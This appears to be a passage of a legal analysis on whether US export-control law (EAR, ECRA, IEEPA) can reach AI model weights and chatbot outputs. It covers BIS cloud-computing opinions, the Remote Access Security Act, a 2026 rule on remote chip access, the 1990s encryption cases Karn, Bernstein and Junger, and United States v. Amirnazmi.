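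Much of the legal commentary is skeptical that controls on open weights would work. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean 2025), a student note in a Berkeley law journal, assesses AI under the factors that § 4817 requires the government to weigh. It concludes that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, but that regulators should keep the question under review. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) agrees that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints".

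In August 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also indicated that the United States did not want export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

By contrast, Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that safety reviews are ineffective unless the government can ban models that fail them, including open ones. It rejects the objection that users can remove the safeguards from open models, since they can do the same to closed ones. But it acknowledges that many people think a ban could not be enforced, because copies spread around the world within minutes.

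The argument for a ban is strongest before an American developer publishes the weights, when one company still holds them and BIS can send it a letter. BIS has much less leverage over a developer in China, even if the chips used for training would give the agency formal jurisdiction.

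## Cloud software and remote access under the export rules

Under the text of the EAR, a control on a model's weights does not restrict the model's outputs. A license requirement applies when someone exports, reexports, transfers or releases a particular item, and an output normally contains none of the weights. To control outputs too, the government has to show either that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it or that the output is itself a controlled item. In its published opinions, BIS rejected the first argument as applied to ordinary cloud services. The regulations better support the second argument, but only for some outputs.

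### Export, release and technology

Under the EAR, as under ECRA, an export is either sending an item out of the United States or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country.

BIS adopted the current definition of "release" in 2016. A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone passes either to a foreign person in speech or writing. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS explained at the time that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that "potential access" to technology is not one either. For example, a visitor who walks past a jet engine does not learn how to build one, and an engineer with the password to a folder of blueprints has only potential access until she opens it.

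The EAR define technology as information "necessary" to develop, produce or use an item. Rozenshtein quotes that word, while Mayer Brown writes that the EAR use "required". Many entries on the control list do use "required", and they cover only the technology peculiarly responsible for the listed item's controlled performance. The general definition also gives "models" as an example of a form technology can take. Mayer Brown traces that word to 1996 or earlier, and it appears among blueprints and diagrams, so it is weak evidence that the rules cover language models.

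### The cloud computing opinions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) issued its first advisory opinion on cloud computing on January 13, 2009. An advisory opinion is a letter in which BIS applies the regulations to facts that someone has described to it. The request described companies that rented out computing capacity over the internet, which customers could use to store data or run programs. Customers had to download some software first, but it was generally open source. The provider could not see what application a customer was running.

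BIS replied that renting out capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". For the same reason, the provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality, which Anthropic found it could not check in June 2026.

A cloud provider still makes an export when it sends software subject to the EAR to a customer. The EAR also apply to unpublished manuals, instructions or consulting advice on how to use the service, because these are technology. Under § 744.6, a provider also needs a license for any service that it knows will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. BIS added that Treasury sanctions might require a license even where its own rules did not.

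Another question in the request was who exports the results of a customer's computation. BIS reasoned that the provider is not the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit of the results. But under the EAR an exporter must be in the United States, so if the customer was abroad, nobody was the exporter. *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), an export lawyer's post on Export Law Blog, called the agency's logic "a bit at odds" with the usual approach.

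BIS restricted remote use when it could attach the restriction to a shipment. One license exception, APP, let companies export certain computers without applying for a license, on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, even remotely. BIS wrote that the condition still applied if the computer ended up with a cloud provider. It exempted systems that pooled so many machines that nobody could tell which one a customer was using.

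The second opinion, *Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports*, dates from January 11, 2011, according to an archived Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) list. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) describes the question as whether a cloud provider would be making a deemed export if its foreign IT administrators might see controlled technology that customers had stored there. BIS answered that it would not. The National Law Review explains that a provider who is not the exporter of the customer's data cannot be making a deemed export of it.

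An AI lab cannot rely on this opinion for its own weights, because when the French engineer in San Francisco opens them, she is looking at her employer's technology and no customer is involved.

The third opinion is the closest to the Toronto prompt. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (November 13, 2014) covers an online store whose customers could use all the features of applications on the seller's servers but never downloaded them. The agency wrote that the foreign user sends data to the cloud for processing and gets the processed data back. It concluded that the store does not export software but might still export technology.

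The request also asked about encryption software that some foreign governments could not download without a license. BIS saw "no basis for a license requirement" if those governments' staff used the same software on a server in the United States. A strict control on a program therefore did not restrict its remote use. If weights are like that software, the lab could need a license to copy them to the Toronto server but not to answer the developer's prompts.

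DeButts (2014) read the three opinions as together fully explaining how the export rules apply to companies that sell software as a service. Mayer Brown notes that the industry has relied on them widely and that they are still on the BIS website. But they are weaker than a regulation because each one addresses a single set of facts, and BIS warned in 2009 that any deviation from those facts might change the result.

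The opinions describe a customer's data going in and coming back processed, as when someone uploads a photograph to an editing program and gets it back with the colors corrected. A language model differs in one way, because it can return information the customer never had. This doesn't affect whether the customer has received the model, but it makes the 2014 remark about technology much more important.

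### Is access a release?

According to Mayer Brown, the June 2026 order treated access through an API as a "release". The best argument for that view may come from a critic of the 2014 opinion. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of a foreign user running Adobe Photoshop on an American server, just as they would on their own computer. If export controls are meant to keep foreigners from using a tool, its location should not matter much. Likewise, a hostile intelligence service that wants to use an AI model to find flaws in software may not care whether it owns the weights.

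But the EAR define a release by what it reveals. As the Harvard essay points out, a Fable user sees the model's answers but never its weights, architecture or source code. The user learns what the model can do, but not how to build or copy it. The essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model's technology.

The rules on ordinary programs also count against the argument. Programmers write human-readable source code, which other software translates into object code that a computer can run. Section 734.13(a)(2) excludes object code from deemed exports. An American company can therefore give a foreign employee in San Francisco a finished program without making a deemed export, even if it would need a license to send the same program to her home country. A remote user gets less than that employee, because the program never leaves the provider's servers.

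This exclusion helps the provider only with foreign persons inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export. For the Toronto prompt, the government would have to argue that the lab had sent the model out of the country, and the lab would do better to cite the 2014 opinion than this exclusion.

The object-code comparison also creates a problem for controls on weights. Nobody writes weights by hand, people cannot read them in any useful sense, and a computer needs them to run the model. A defense lawyer could argue that they are closer to object code than to source code or technology, and that the French engineer can open them without a license. BIS avoided this problem in 2025 by classifying weights as technology in 4E091. According to the Harvard essay, giving employees access to weights is probably a release of technology. BIS's classification supports that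 view, but no statute settles the question.

### Copying a model through its answers

Another argument for wider reach depends on distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model a large number of prompts and trains another model to imitate its answers. The new model can pick up some of the first one's abilities without its developer ever seeing the original weights. Anthropic has warned that foreign labs such as DeepSeek do this to its models. The argument is that if enough answers can substitute for the weights, selling access is a slow way of exporting the model.

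The Harvard essay gives two replies. First, distillation is only a possibility when a user opens an account, and BIS does not treat potential access as a release. Second, the EAR exclude object code from deemed exports, even though programmers can, with a lot of effort, work backward from it to something like the source code. The second reply is only an analogy. Congress limited deemed exports to technology and source code, and did not adopt a general principle that things are safe to share if they are hard to reverse engineer.

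The AI Diffusion Rule is better evidence. In it, BIS addressed training on another model's answers by counting extra computing power toward the new model's total, and did not treat the answers as the old model's weights.

The argument also covers far more people than pose a distillation risk. If an answer averages 500 tokens, a developer needs two million answers to collect a billion tokens. Someone in Toronto who asks 20 questions a day gets 7,300 answers in a year. Providers can look for customers who query on the developer's scale, and it would be reasonable to propose a rule against distillation that requires them to do so. But the risk of distillation does not make each answer the Toronto user receives an export of the model.

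### When an answer is technology

The strongest argument for controlling outputs, which Rozenshtein raised about answers that help with cyberattacks, is that an answer is itself technology if someone needs the information in it to develop or use a controlled item. The answer is plainly "released", because the user receives it. The cloud opinions do not rule this argument out. BIS counted instructions and consulting advice as possible technology in 2009, and in 2014 it expressly acknowledged that a cloud service might export technology without exporting software.

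Suppose an engineer in Shanghai is building a system that installs spyware on other people's phones and controls it remotely. The control list includes software specially designed to deliver and control such programs, and technology for developing that software. The engineer describes the design to a model running in the United States and asks for help with the part that sends commands to the phones. The model returns a detailed, unpublished design that makes the system work. Because that answer is specific information for developing a controlled item and has gone from the United States to China, it is plausibly an export of technology, and the lab would probably need a license. If the answer included working code, the code might also be controlled software.

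Suppose the same engineer asks what a buffer overflow is, a common programming error that lets too much input spill into parts of a computer's memory where it does not belong. A correct explanation from the model might well be useful to an attacker, but the information is in textbooks and on public websites, so it counts as published and the EAR do not apply. It is also too general to be responsible for the controlled performance of any particular tool. The engineer's nationality and bad intentions do not make it controlled technology, although the separate rules on weapons and military intelligence could still restrict what an American company may do for the engineer.

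Code that demonstrates a newly found vulnerability is harder to classify, because an attacker can use it to break in and a defender needs much the same information to fix the flaw. The control list exempts some cybersecurity technology when people share it to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. A provider may not be able to tell from a single request whether the exemption applies.

A provider might also deny that it is the exporter. In 2009 BIS said that a cloud company does not export the results of its customers' computations, and an AI lab could argue that its model's answers are such results. I doubt this argument would work as well for a lab, because the cloud company in 2009 could not see what its customers were running.

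 The lab's own model composes the answer, and the lab's filters decide whether to send it.

This argument's main weakness is that it supports only a narrow control, while the June order covered two whole models. The Harvard essay adds that answers nobody has yet requested are again only potential access. Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all foreign use would need a preventive justification, namely that the company's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. Anthropic and the government disagreed on that factual question. Even if the government was right, an ordinary output, such as a cover letter written for someone in Toronto, would still not be controlled technology under the EAR.

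### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered a bill, the *Remote Access Security Act*, that would give Commerce the missing power. It would amend ECRA to let the Secretary control "the remote access of items" by foreign persons, alongside exports, reexports and transfers. The bill defines remote access as access to an item through a network, including the internet or a cloud service, from somewhere other than the item's physical location. The Secretary would also have to determine that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

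The bill does not mention AI models, weights or outputs, but its definition would probably cover the Toronto prompt if a model is an item. It would also cover a foreign student in Boston who used a model running in Virginia, because the definition depends on the distance between the user and the item, not on a border between them. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations but would not need their approval. The bill would also extend § 4813(b) to remote access, so IEEPA's exceptions, including the one for informational materials, would limit the new power too.

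The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). The sponsor, Republican Mike Lawler of New York, had introduced an earlier version in April 2024. That version reached the Senate Banking Committee, according to POPVOX's *H.R. 8152 Remote Access Security Act*, but never became law. The 2026 bill went to the same committee, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. FDD Action endorsed the bill's Senate companion, S. 3519, in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

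Lawler's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed in June to add the bill to the annual defense bill. The defense text that a senior House Republican released on December 8 has a provision on remote access, but as reported it concerns chips. Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) cites Chris McGuire, a former White House official, as saying the provision would make Commerce require licenses for remote access to AI chips. As of December 8, the House had not yet voted on that text, and the general power over remote access was still a proposal.

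Critics of the June order cite the bill because it would seem unnecessary if Commerce already had the power. Mayer Brown argues that the bill reflects a legislative judgment that BIS would need more authority, and Rozenshtein makes a similar point. The House debate on the bill (Congressional Record 2026) gives them some support, since Lawler told the House that physical export controls, as written, "do not apply to remote access of items".

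Gabe Amo, the Democrat who managed the debate for his party, was more careful, saying that the laws "do not explicitly cover" remote access. That wording would also fit a bill meant to remove doubt. Most of the speakers were worried about Chinese companies renting American chips. Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, mentioned access to tools for offensive cyber operations, which is closer to the concern about Fable 5. But he also told the House that the bill defined remote access by reference to people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, whereas the text covers any foreign person. The debate is therefore an unreliable guide to the details of the bill, let alone to those of ECRA.

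Courts are usually cautious about using a later Congress's views to interpret an earlier law, and only one chamber had voted on this bill. Crowell & Moring explain that BIS does not consider cloud services to be exports. The House was trying to change the result of that position, so citing both the opinions and the bill partly counts the same fact twice. The opinions deserve more weight because in them BIS explained what its own regulations meant.

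The inference also applies only to remote access. A bill about accessing an item over a network is not evidence that Commerce lacks power over a model's answer that is itself controlled technology.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted one kind of remote access in November 2026, without waiting for Congress. It filed an interim final rule on November 16, which took effect on November 19 while the agency collected public comments. The rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip controls by using data centers in third countries. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

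The rule adds § 744.24 to the EAR. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule therefore treats a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company as Chinese.

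"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Operators must combine the computing power of linked data centers that share work as one system.

BIS placed the rule among the EAR's end-use controls, in the same part as the military-intelligence provision that Lutnick used in June. In its announcement, BIS mentioned neither a national emergency nor a new statute. The license requirement applies to the export, reexport or transfer of a chip, which ECRA already lets Commerce control. Remote access matters because it is what the chip will be used for. BIS had taken a similar approach in the license exception it discussed in 2009, which set conditions on who could use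 an exported computer remotely.

One provision goes further and requires data centers that were already providing significant computing power to the listed customers to get a license within 90 days to continue, or "face future export restrictions". This comes close to licensing the service itself, but the stated consequence is trouble getting more chips, which again depends on Commerce's power over hardware. Morrison Foerster also reports that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier arrangements of this kind, so the agency may be moving away from its old position.

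The law firm Wiley's client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule considerably narrows, but does not entirely overturn, BIS's position that a user who runs software on someone else's server has not received the software. That seems right for now, since BIS restricted the supply of chips to some of those servers but did not withdraw its position.

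The rule therefore changes little for ordinary access to models. A French engineer or a developer at a Canadian company in Toronto can send prompts as before. It is less clear how the rule applies to a very large Chinese customer that uses a model through an API without renting chips directly. The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a listed company, and running a model on that company's prompts might count if it took more than the threshold amount. Even then, the license would be for the chips, whether or not the model's answers contained attack code.

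The rule affects weights more directly, because it formally removed the unenforced entry 4E091 along with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Unpublished weights in the United States are still subject to the EAR, so BIS can still restrict them through an is-informed letter or an end-use control. But the control list no longer has an entry that classes weights as technology, so a lawyer arguing that they are closer to object code has one less text to address.

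## Encryption code controlled under IEEPA in the 1990s

Commerce has controlled software under IEEPA before. Congress let the Export Administration Act of 1979, the statute behind the EAR until ECRA, expire on August 20, 1994. President Bill Clinton had declared a national emergency the day before and kept the regulations in force under IEEPA. Congress later revived the Act temporarily, but it lapsed again in August 2001. In *Executive Order No. 13222*, President George W. Bush told officials to keep carrying out its provisions "to the extent permitted by law", an arrangement that lasted until 2018.

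Encryption software came under IEEPA export controls in 1996. Three people who wanted to share encryption code sued the government, and their cases are the closest thing to a precedent for using the Act to control an AI model.

### Executive Order 13026

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996, the State Department controlled encryption software as a munition because encryption made foreign communications harder for American intelligence agencies to read. *Executive Order 13026* (Clinton, 1996) moved nonmilitary encryption products to the Commerce Department's control list that November. Clinton relied on IEEPA and described the move as a further step in dealing with the emergency declared in 1994.

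Clinton wrote in his order that Commerce must control the software for its "functional capacity" and not for any informational value, so he told Commerce not to treat it as "technology", the EAR's word for controlled information. Government lawyers later argued in court that the rules regulated what the code did, not the ideas in it. The order also set aside the parts of the expired Act that required Commerce to consider whether buyers could get the same product abroad.

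Commerce issued its rule on December 30. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarized it in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997). Exporters needed a license to send encryption software anywhere except Canada, with exceptions for some weaker products. Putting the code on a website counted as an export unless the owner took precautions against foreign downloads. The rule covered code on a disk but not the same code printed in a book.

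Commerce also withdrew the EAR's exclusion for published software from encryption code, so people needed a license to export even code that anyone could already download. Open-weight AI models are outside the EAR because of the same exclusion, but it is only a regulation, and Commerce has removed it for one kind of software before.

### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department in 1994 whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that includes printed source code. The department did not object to the book, but when Karn asked about a diskette containing the same code, it classified the diskette as a munition.

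Karn sued and lost. Richey (1996), in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, assumed that the code was speech but found that the government was not regulating it for the ideas it expressed. Such a rule has to pass only a moderate test, from a 1968 Supreme Court case about burning draft cards. It must serve an important interest and restrict speech no more than that interest requires. Karn argued that foreigners could already get the code online, but Richey would not second-guess the president's judgment that exporting it was harmful.

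President Clinton moved encryption export controls to the Commerce Department while Karn was appealing. The D.C. Circuit therefore sent the case back in *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997) so that the trial court could consider the new rule. Two years later, in *Karn v. United States Department of State*, a new judge at the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered a hearing on whether the book and the diskette differed for someone trying to produce a working program. The court never ruled on that question. In January 2000 Commerce let people export publicly available source code, and Karn wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000) that he had allowed the court to dismiss his suit as moot.

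As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper, in source code and in English instructions for programmers. The State Department told him he needed a license to publish any of them, and dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued.

Patel ruled for Bernstein in August 1997. She held that Commerce's rule was a prior restraint, meaning it required people to get official permission before speaking. Courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of punishment afterward. Her injunction protected only Bernstein and others who used or published his program, and she suspended it while the government appealed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

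In *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, Fletcher (1999) upheld Patel's judgment for a divided Ninth Circuit panel, on somewhat narrower grounds. Less than five months later, in September, the court's judges voted to rehear the case with a larger panel, and Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, withdrew the opinion, so it has no force as precedent. Patel dismissed the case in 2003, citing the government's "repeated assurances" that Bernstein's work was not prohibited. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) notes that this left Peter Junger's case as the leading one.

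Junger taught a course on computers and the law in Cleveland and wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a license but a printed chapter of his textbook did not.

In *Junger v. Daley*, Gwin (1998) sided with the government. He compared source code to the circuitry in a telephone that scrambles calls, reasoning that a recipe only instructs a cook, whereas code does the job itself. Karn's lawyers disputed this on the facts. In Venable's *Plaintiff's Reply Memo* (1998), they argued that source code encrypts nothing until an engineer combines it with other routines and turns it into a working program. They compared it to bomb-making instructions, which the government generally can't censor even though it can ban bombs.

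The Sixth Circuit reversed Gwin's decision in *Junger v. Daley* (Martin 2000), holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. What the code can do still matters in judging how strong the government's reasons for regulating it are. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would directly reduce it. Commerce had just loosened the encryption rules, so Martin sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether they passed this test.

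### Whether IEEPA authorized the controls

The courts said much less about IEEPA than about free speech. Patel discussed the statute most fully. She declined to decide whether Clinton had exceeded his powers under it, because the Supreme Court had recently discouraged that kind of review where Congress left a decision to the president. But she thought she could review Commerce's rule, and she found that IEEPA authorized it.

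Bernstein argued that no foreigner had an interest in his software, Snuffle, as § 1702 requires. Patel replied that the section was broad enough to cover many kinds of property and interest, direct and indirect, and that it covered encryption software. She did not name any foreigner with an interest in Snuffle or explain what the interest was. If wanting a copy is enough, the requirement excludes almost nothing. A lawyer defending an IEEPA order that covered the Toronto prompt could cite this passage, but it contains no reasoning about what the Canadian developer's interest would be.

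She also rejected the argument that the software was a personal communication, because IEEPA protects only personal communications that transfer nothing of value, and companies stood to earn billions of dollars from encryption.

IEEPA's exception for informational materials did not at the time cover exports that the Export Administration Act controlled for national security and certain other reasons. Bernstein argued that this meant only exports controlled in April 1994, when Congress had last amended the exception and encryption was not yet on Commerce's list. Patel held that later additions counted too, so the government had taken encryption out of the exception by adding it to the list. She therefore did not need to decide whether software is informational material. Her reasoning depends on a statute that ECRA has since replaced, so it may not help the government defend an export order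 on an AI model.

Gwin held that he had no power to review the president's use of IEEPA, but wrote that the president "clearly has statutory authority" under it to extend export controls in general. He relied on *United States v. Spawr Optical Research*, a 1982 Ninth Circuit decision about people who had exported laser mirrors without a license during an earlier lapse. President Ford had kept the regulations in force during that lapse, before IEEPA existed, under the Trading with the Enemy Act. The appeals court found that Congress had known about this practice and approved it.

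IEEPA requires a threat with a substantial foreign source. Karn's lawyers raised the more basic objection that the only emergency was Congress's own failure to renew a law. Clinton (1996) came close to conceding this in *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Encryption Products Export Controls*, where he wrote that the expiry of the Act had "necessitated" the emergency. The government could answer that the threat came from what foreign buyers would do once the controls were gone. It could also cite a 1977 House report, quoted by Patel, in which the committee working on IEEPA said it expected presidents to use the new law in this way if the Act lapsed. That report is good evidence of what Congress intended, but it is hard to reconcile with the words of § 1701.

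No appeals court decided whether IEEPA authorized controls on software. The D.C. Circuit had asked the trial court to look at the IEEPA rule, but Karn's case ended before it did. Martin did not discuss IEEPA's limits, and Fletcher's opinion dealt mostly with prior restraint. The support for using IEEPA to control software therefore consists of Patel's ruling, a general remark by Gwin and a decision about mirrors under an older statute.

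Patel observed in a footnote that IEEPA, unlike the Export Administration Act, did not appear to rule out judicial review of an agency's actions. ECRA, like the older Act, exempts most export-control actions from the usual judicial review. A developer might therefore find it easier to challenge an IEEPA order in court than a Commerce letter like the one Anthropic received.

### Weights as speech

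*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, and the encryption cases contain arguments for both sides.

The arguments against treating weights as speech draw on the judges' reasons for protecting source code. Martin protected it because programmers use it to communicate. Fletcher emphasized that it is meant for people to read, and that a computer cannot run it until another program has translated it. People cannot read weights, but a computer can use them directly. That makes weights more like object code, which Martin's holding does not mention, or the telephone circuitry in Gwin's comparison.

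Developers often publish weights so that other researchers can study and improve them, which is roughly what Bernstein wanted to do with Snuffle. Patel held that code can be highly functional and still be speech. Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read either. Musicians can read a score, but specialists have to run experiments on a model to find out what even a small part of its weights does.

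On these precedents, the arguments against treating model weights as protected speech are stronger than the arguments for it, especially when a company like Anthropic keeps its weights secret and so isn't communicating anything with them. A developer could much more easily claim protection for a paper about the model or for the source code used to train it.

Calling weights "technology," as BIS did in a 2025 entry it has since removed, would help a developer challenge the control. Clinton had avoided that label for encryption because technology is information, and a control on information invites a free-speech challenge. If the government called weights software instead, it could repeat the argument that it was regulating a function, which would be easier to defend in court. But the control would be narrower if weights were then treated like object code, because the rules on deemed exports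 would no longer cover a French engineer who opens them in San Francisco.

### Outputs as speech

People can read a model's outputs, which makes them much easier to defend as speech than its weights. An explanation in English doesn't lose its protection just because it is useful. Gwin upheld the encryption rules partly because they did not restrict printed code or academic discussion, but a control on a chatbot's answers would restrict that kind of expression. Clinton's distinction between function and information is also hard to apply to a chatbot, since its function is to provide information.

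The distinction works better when the answer is a program. If a model returns code that breaks into a server, the user can run it with little further effort, and the government could argue that it is controlling a tool. Under Martin's approach the code would still be speech, but the danger would weigh in the government's favor.

To control a model's answer as technology under the EAR, the government has to say it is restricting the answer because of the information in it, a rationale Clinton's order was written to avoid. A court might then apply a stricter test than the one the encryption rules faced. That test would not rule out every such control. Richey noted that in 1978 the Ninth Circuit had upheld the State Department's technical data rules by reading them narrowly, and a control limited to detailed designs for listed weapons or spyware might also survive that way.

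Commerce's 1996 encryption rule required people to get a license before giving foreigners technical help if they intended to aid the development of encryption products abroad. Teaching or discussing cryptography did not by itself show that intent. A similar rule for AI could cover a provider that knowingly helps a foreign spyware maker, but not one whose model explains how a common programming error works. Judge Patel found the 1996 provision unenforceable because it depended on definitions in the rules she had struck down, so no court reviewed it separately.

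It is less clear whose speech an output is. Fletcher relied on Bernstein's own right to speak, not on the right of foreigners to hear him, and all three plaintiffs wanted to share code that a person had written. Nobody at an AI company writes or reads most of its model's answers. The company could argue that it speaks through the model it trained, or that American users have a right to receive what the model produces. The encryption cases do not settle which argument is right, but they suggest that aiming an order at foreign audiences would not by itself exempt it from the First Amendment, since the government did not claim in *Bernstein* that cutting a speaker off from foreign readers did the speaker no harm.

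### Safeguards in a licensing scheme

If weights or outputs are speech, a licensing scheme for them needs certain protections. Patel took three from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship: officials must decide within a short, fixed time, the applicant must be able to get a prompt court ruling, and officials who want to stop the speech must go to court and prove their case. The rules must also give officials real standards to apply, because otherwise they can refuse a license to someone whose views they dislike.

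Commerce's 1996 rule failed on all of these points. The agency had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but there was no time limit after a referral. Applicants could appeal only within the agency. Officials judged each application by whether the export was consistent with "national security and foreign policy interests", which Fletcher called little better than no constraint.

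The June 2026 order to Anthropic would have done no better. It applied until further notice and took effect before any judge had seen the evidence. Under the military-intelligence rule that Lutnick cited, BIS applies a presumption of denial, so the applicant has to prove its case. The order named a risk but gave Anthropic no test for showing that a particular customer was safe.

These requirements apply only if the scheme is aimed closely enough at expression. Gwin thought the encryption rules were not aimed closely enough, since people mostly export encryption software to use it. BIS could make the same argument about weights, but it would be harder to make about a service that writes essays and answers questions.

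Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme for weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. Deadlines and access to a judge would slow BIS somewhat, but without them it could lose the whole scheme if a court later decided that weights were protected speech, as Commerce did in Judge Patel's court.

A license requirement might still fail under Martin's test, which called for evidence that a rule would reduce a real harm. Anthropic says a Chinese company's published model can already do what the Amazon report described. If so, a court applying that test could ask what the order achieved. Richey and Gwin would have been less demanding, since both thought the government could limit further exports of encryption software even if foreigners could already get some of it elsewhere.

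### Limits of the precedent

The encryption controls are weaker support for a new emergency order than they first appear. Clinton used IEEPA to maintain a system that Congress had written, during a lapse in the statute that Congress had foreseen. ECRA has no expiry date, so there is no such lapse now. A president who used IEEPA to control an AI model would be adding to Congress's system or going around it, and could not rely in the same way on the congressional approval that mattered in *Spawr*. The Supreme Court's tariff decision, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, also limits how broadly presidents can read IEEPA.

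The government has a partial answer, because Clinton did more than continue the old rules. Encryption software of this kind was not on Commerce's list when the Act expired. He added it two years into the emergency, on terms the Act did not contain. But the State Department had already controlled the same products under the Arms Export Control Act, which had not lapsed. In a memorandum issued with the order, Clinton wrote that the products should return to the munitions list if a new export statute could not control them adequately. He was therefore moving an existing control from one department to another, while a president who imposed an emergency control on a model would be creating a new one.

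The cases also concerned only copies of programs. Commerce defined "export" more broadly for encryption than for other software, and counted making code available for foreigners to download as an export even if no foreigner downloaded it, but the definition still concerned the transfer of the software itself. Karn wanted to send a diskette abroad, and Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish their code. None of them offered to encrypt foreigners' messages on an American computer and send back the results. The Toronto server is a fairly close match for Karn's diskette, but nothing in the three cases corresponds to the Toronto prompt.

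## Software made to order for Iran: United States v. Amirnazmi

In *Bernstein*, Judge Patel left open whether software counts as informational material under IEEPA's exception. Fourteen years later, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, came closer to the question in *United States v. Amirnazmi* (Scirica, 2011). It upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had sold planning software to Iran, ruling that the Treasury could deny the exception to material made to order for a particular buyer. An AI model writes its answers to order, so the government could cite the ruling to argue that outputs fall outside the exception.

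### The text and history of the exception

Until 1988, courts generally let the government apply embargoes to books and films, reasoning that the embargoes restricted the flow of dollars to hostile countries and affected ideas only incidentally. The government seized several shipments of magazines and books from embargoed countries. The Treasury allowed people to import such material only if they paid into blocked American accounts, which in practice amounted to a ban.

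Congress responded in August 1988 with the Berman Amendment, named for Representative Howard Berman of California. It took away the president's power to regulate, directly or indirectly, trade in "publications, films, posters, phonograph records, photographs, microfilms, microfiche, tapes, or other informational materials".

OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, rewrote its rules the following February and read the amendment narrowly. It excluded anything intangible, such as a telecommunications transmission, and any material that did not yet exist when the parties made their deal. Courts disagreed about how much freedom OFAC had. A federal judge in Florida ruled in 1989 that it could not exclude original artwork. A year later, a judge in New York let it block an $8.7 million deal by the owner of the ABC network to televise the 1991 Pan American Games from Havana, because a broadcast was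 intangible.

In April 1994 Congress overrode OFAC on that point. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* section, protects the import and export of "any information or informational materials", whether commercial or not, "regardless of format or medium of transmission", so an essay sent by email has the same protection as a printed one. Congress also added compact disks, CD ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds to the statute's non-exhaustive list of examples.

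Congress did not mention OFAC's other restriction, and OFAC kept it. The Iran rules, which FindLaw reproduces, deny the exception to material "not fully created and in existence at the date of the transactions". They also deny it to substantive or artistic changes to existing material and to marketing and business consulting services. Paying an advance for an unfinished work is one of the rules' examples of a prohibited deal, and helping to create a work is another. Under this rule alone, an American publisher could buy a finished novel from an author in Tehran but could not pay the author to write one. (OFAC issued a general license for ordinary publishing in December 2004.)

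### ChemPlan and its customers

Ali Amirnazmi, a dual citizen of the United States and Iran, founded TranTech Consultants in 1981. Its main product, ChemPlan, combined a database of chemical processes with a planning tool. Some of the data were public and some came from Amirnazmi's own analysis. Users could change the inputs to see what a product would cost to make under different market conditions. ChemPlan's customers included Dow Chemical.

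President Clinton declared an emergency over Iran in March 1995 and used IEEPA to ban most exports to the country that May. In 1997 Amirnazmi licensed ChemPlan to Iran's state-owned National Petrochemical Company for $64,000 and traveled there to demonstrate it. He sold the company an update for $18,000 the next year, and later wrote to offer it versions designed for its needs. In 2006 he met President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad in New York and offered Iran his expertise.

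Two years later he signed a new ChemPlan license with the petrochemical company for $270,000, to take effect once the software was running on its computers. He also signed preliminary agreements with other Iranian companies to supply technology for two chemical plants and to set up a joint venture that would have received ChemPlan.

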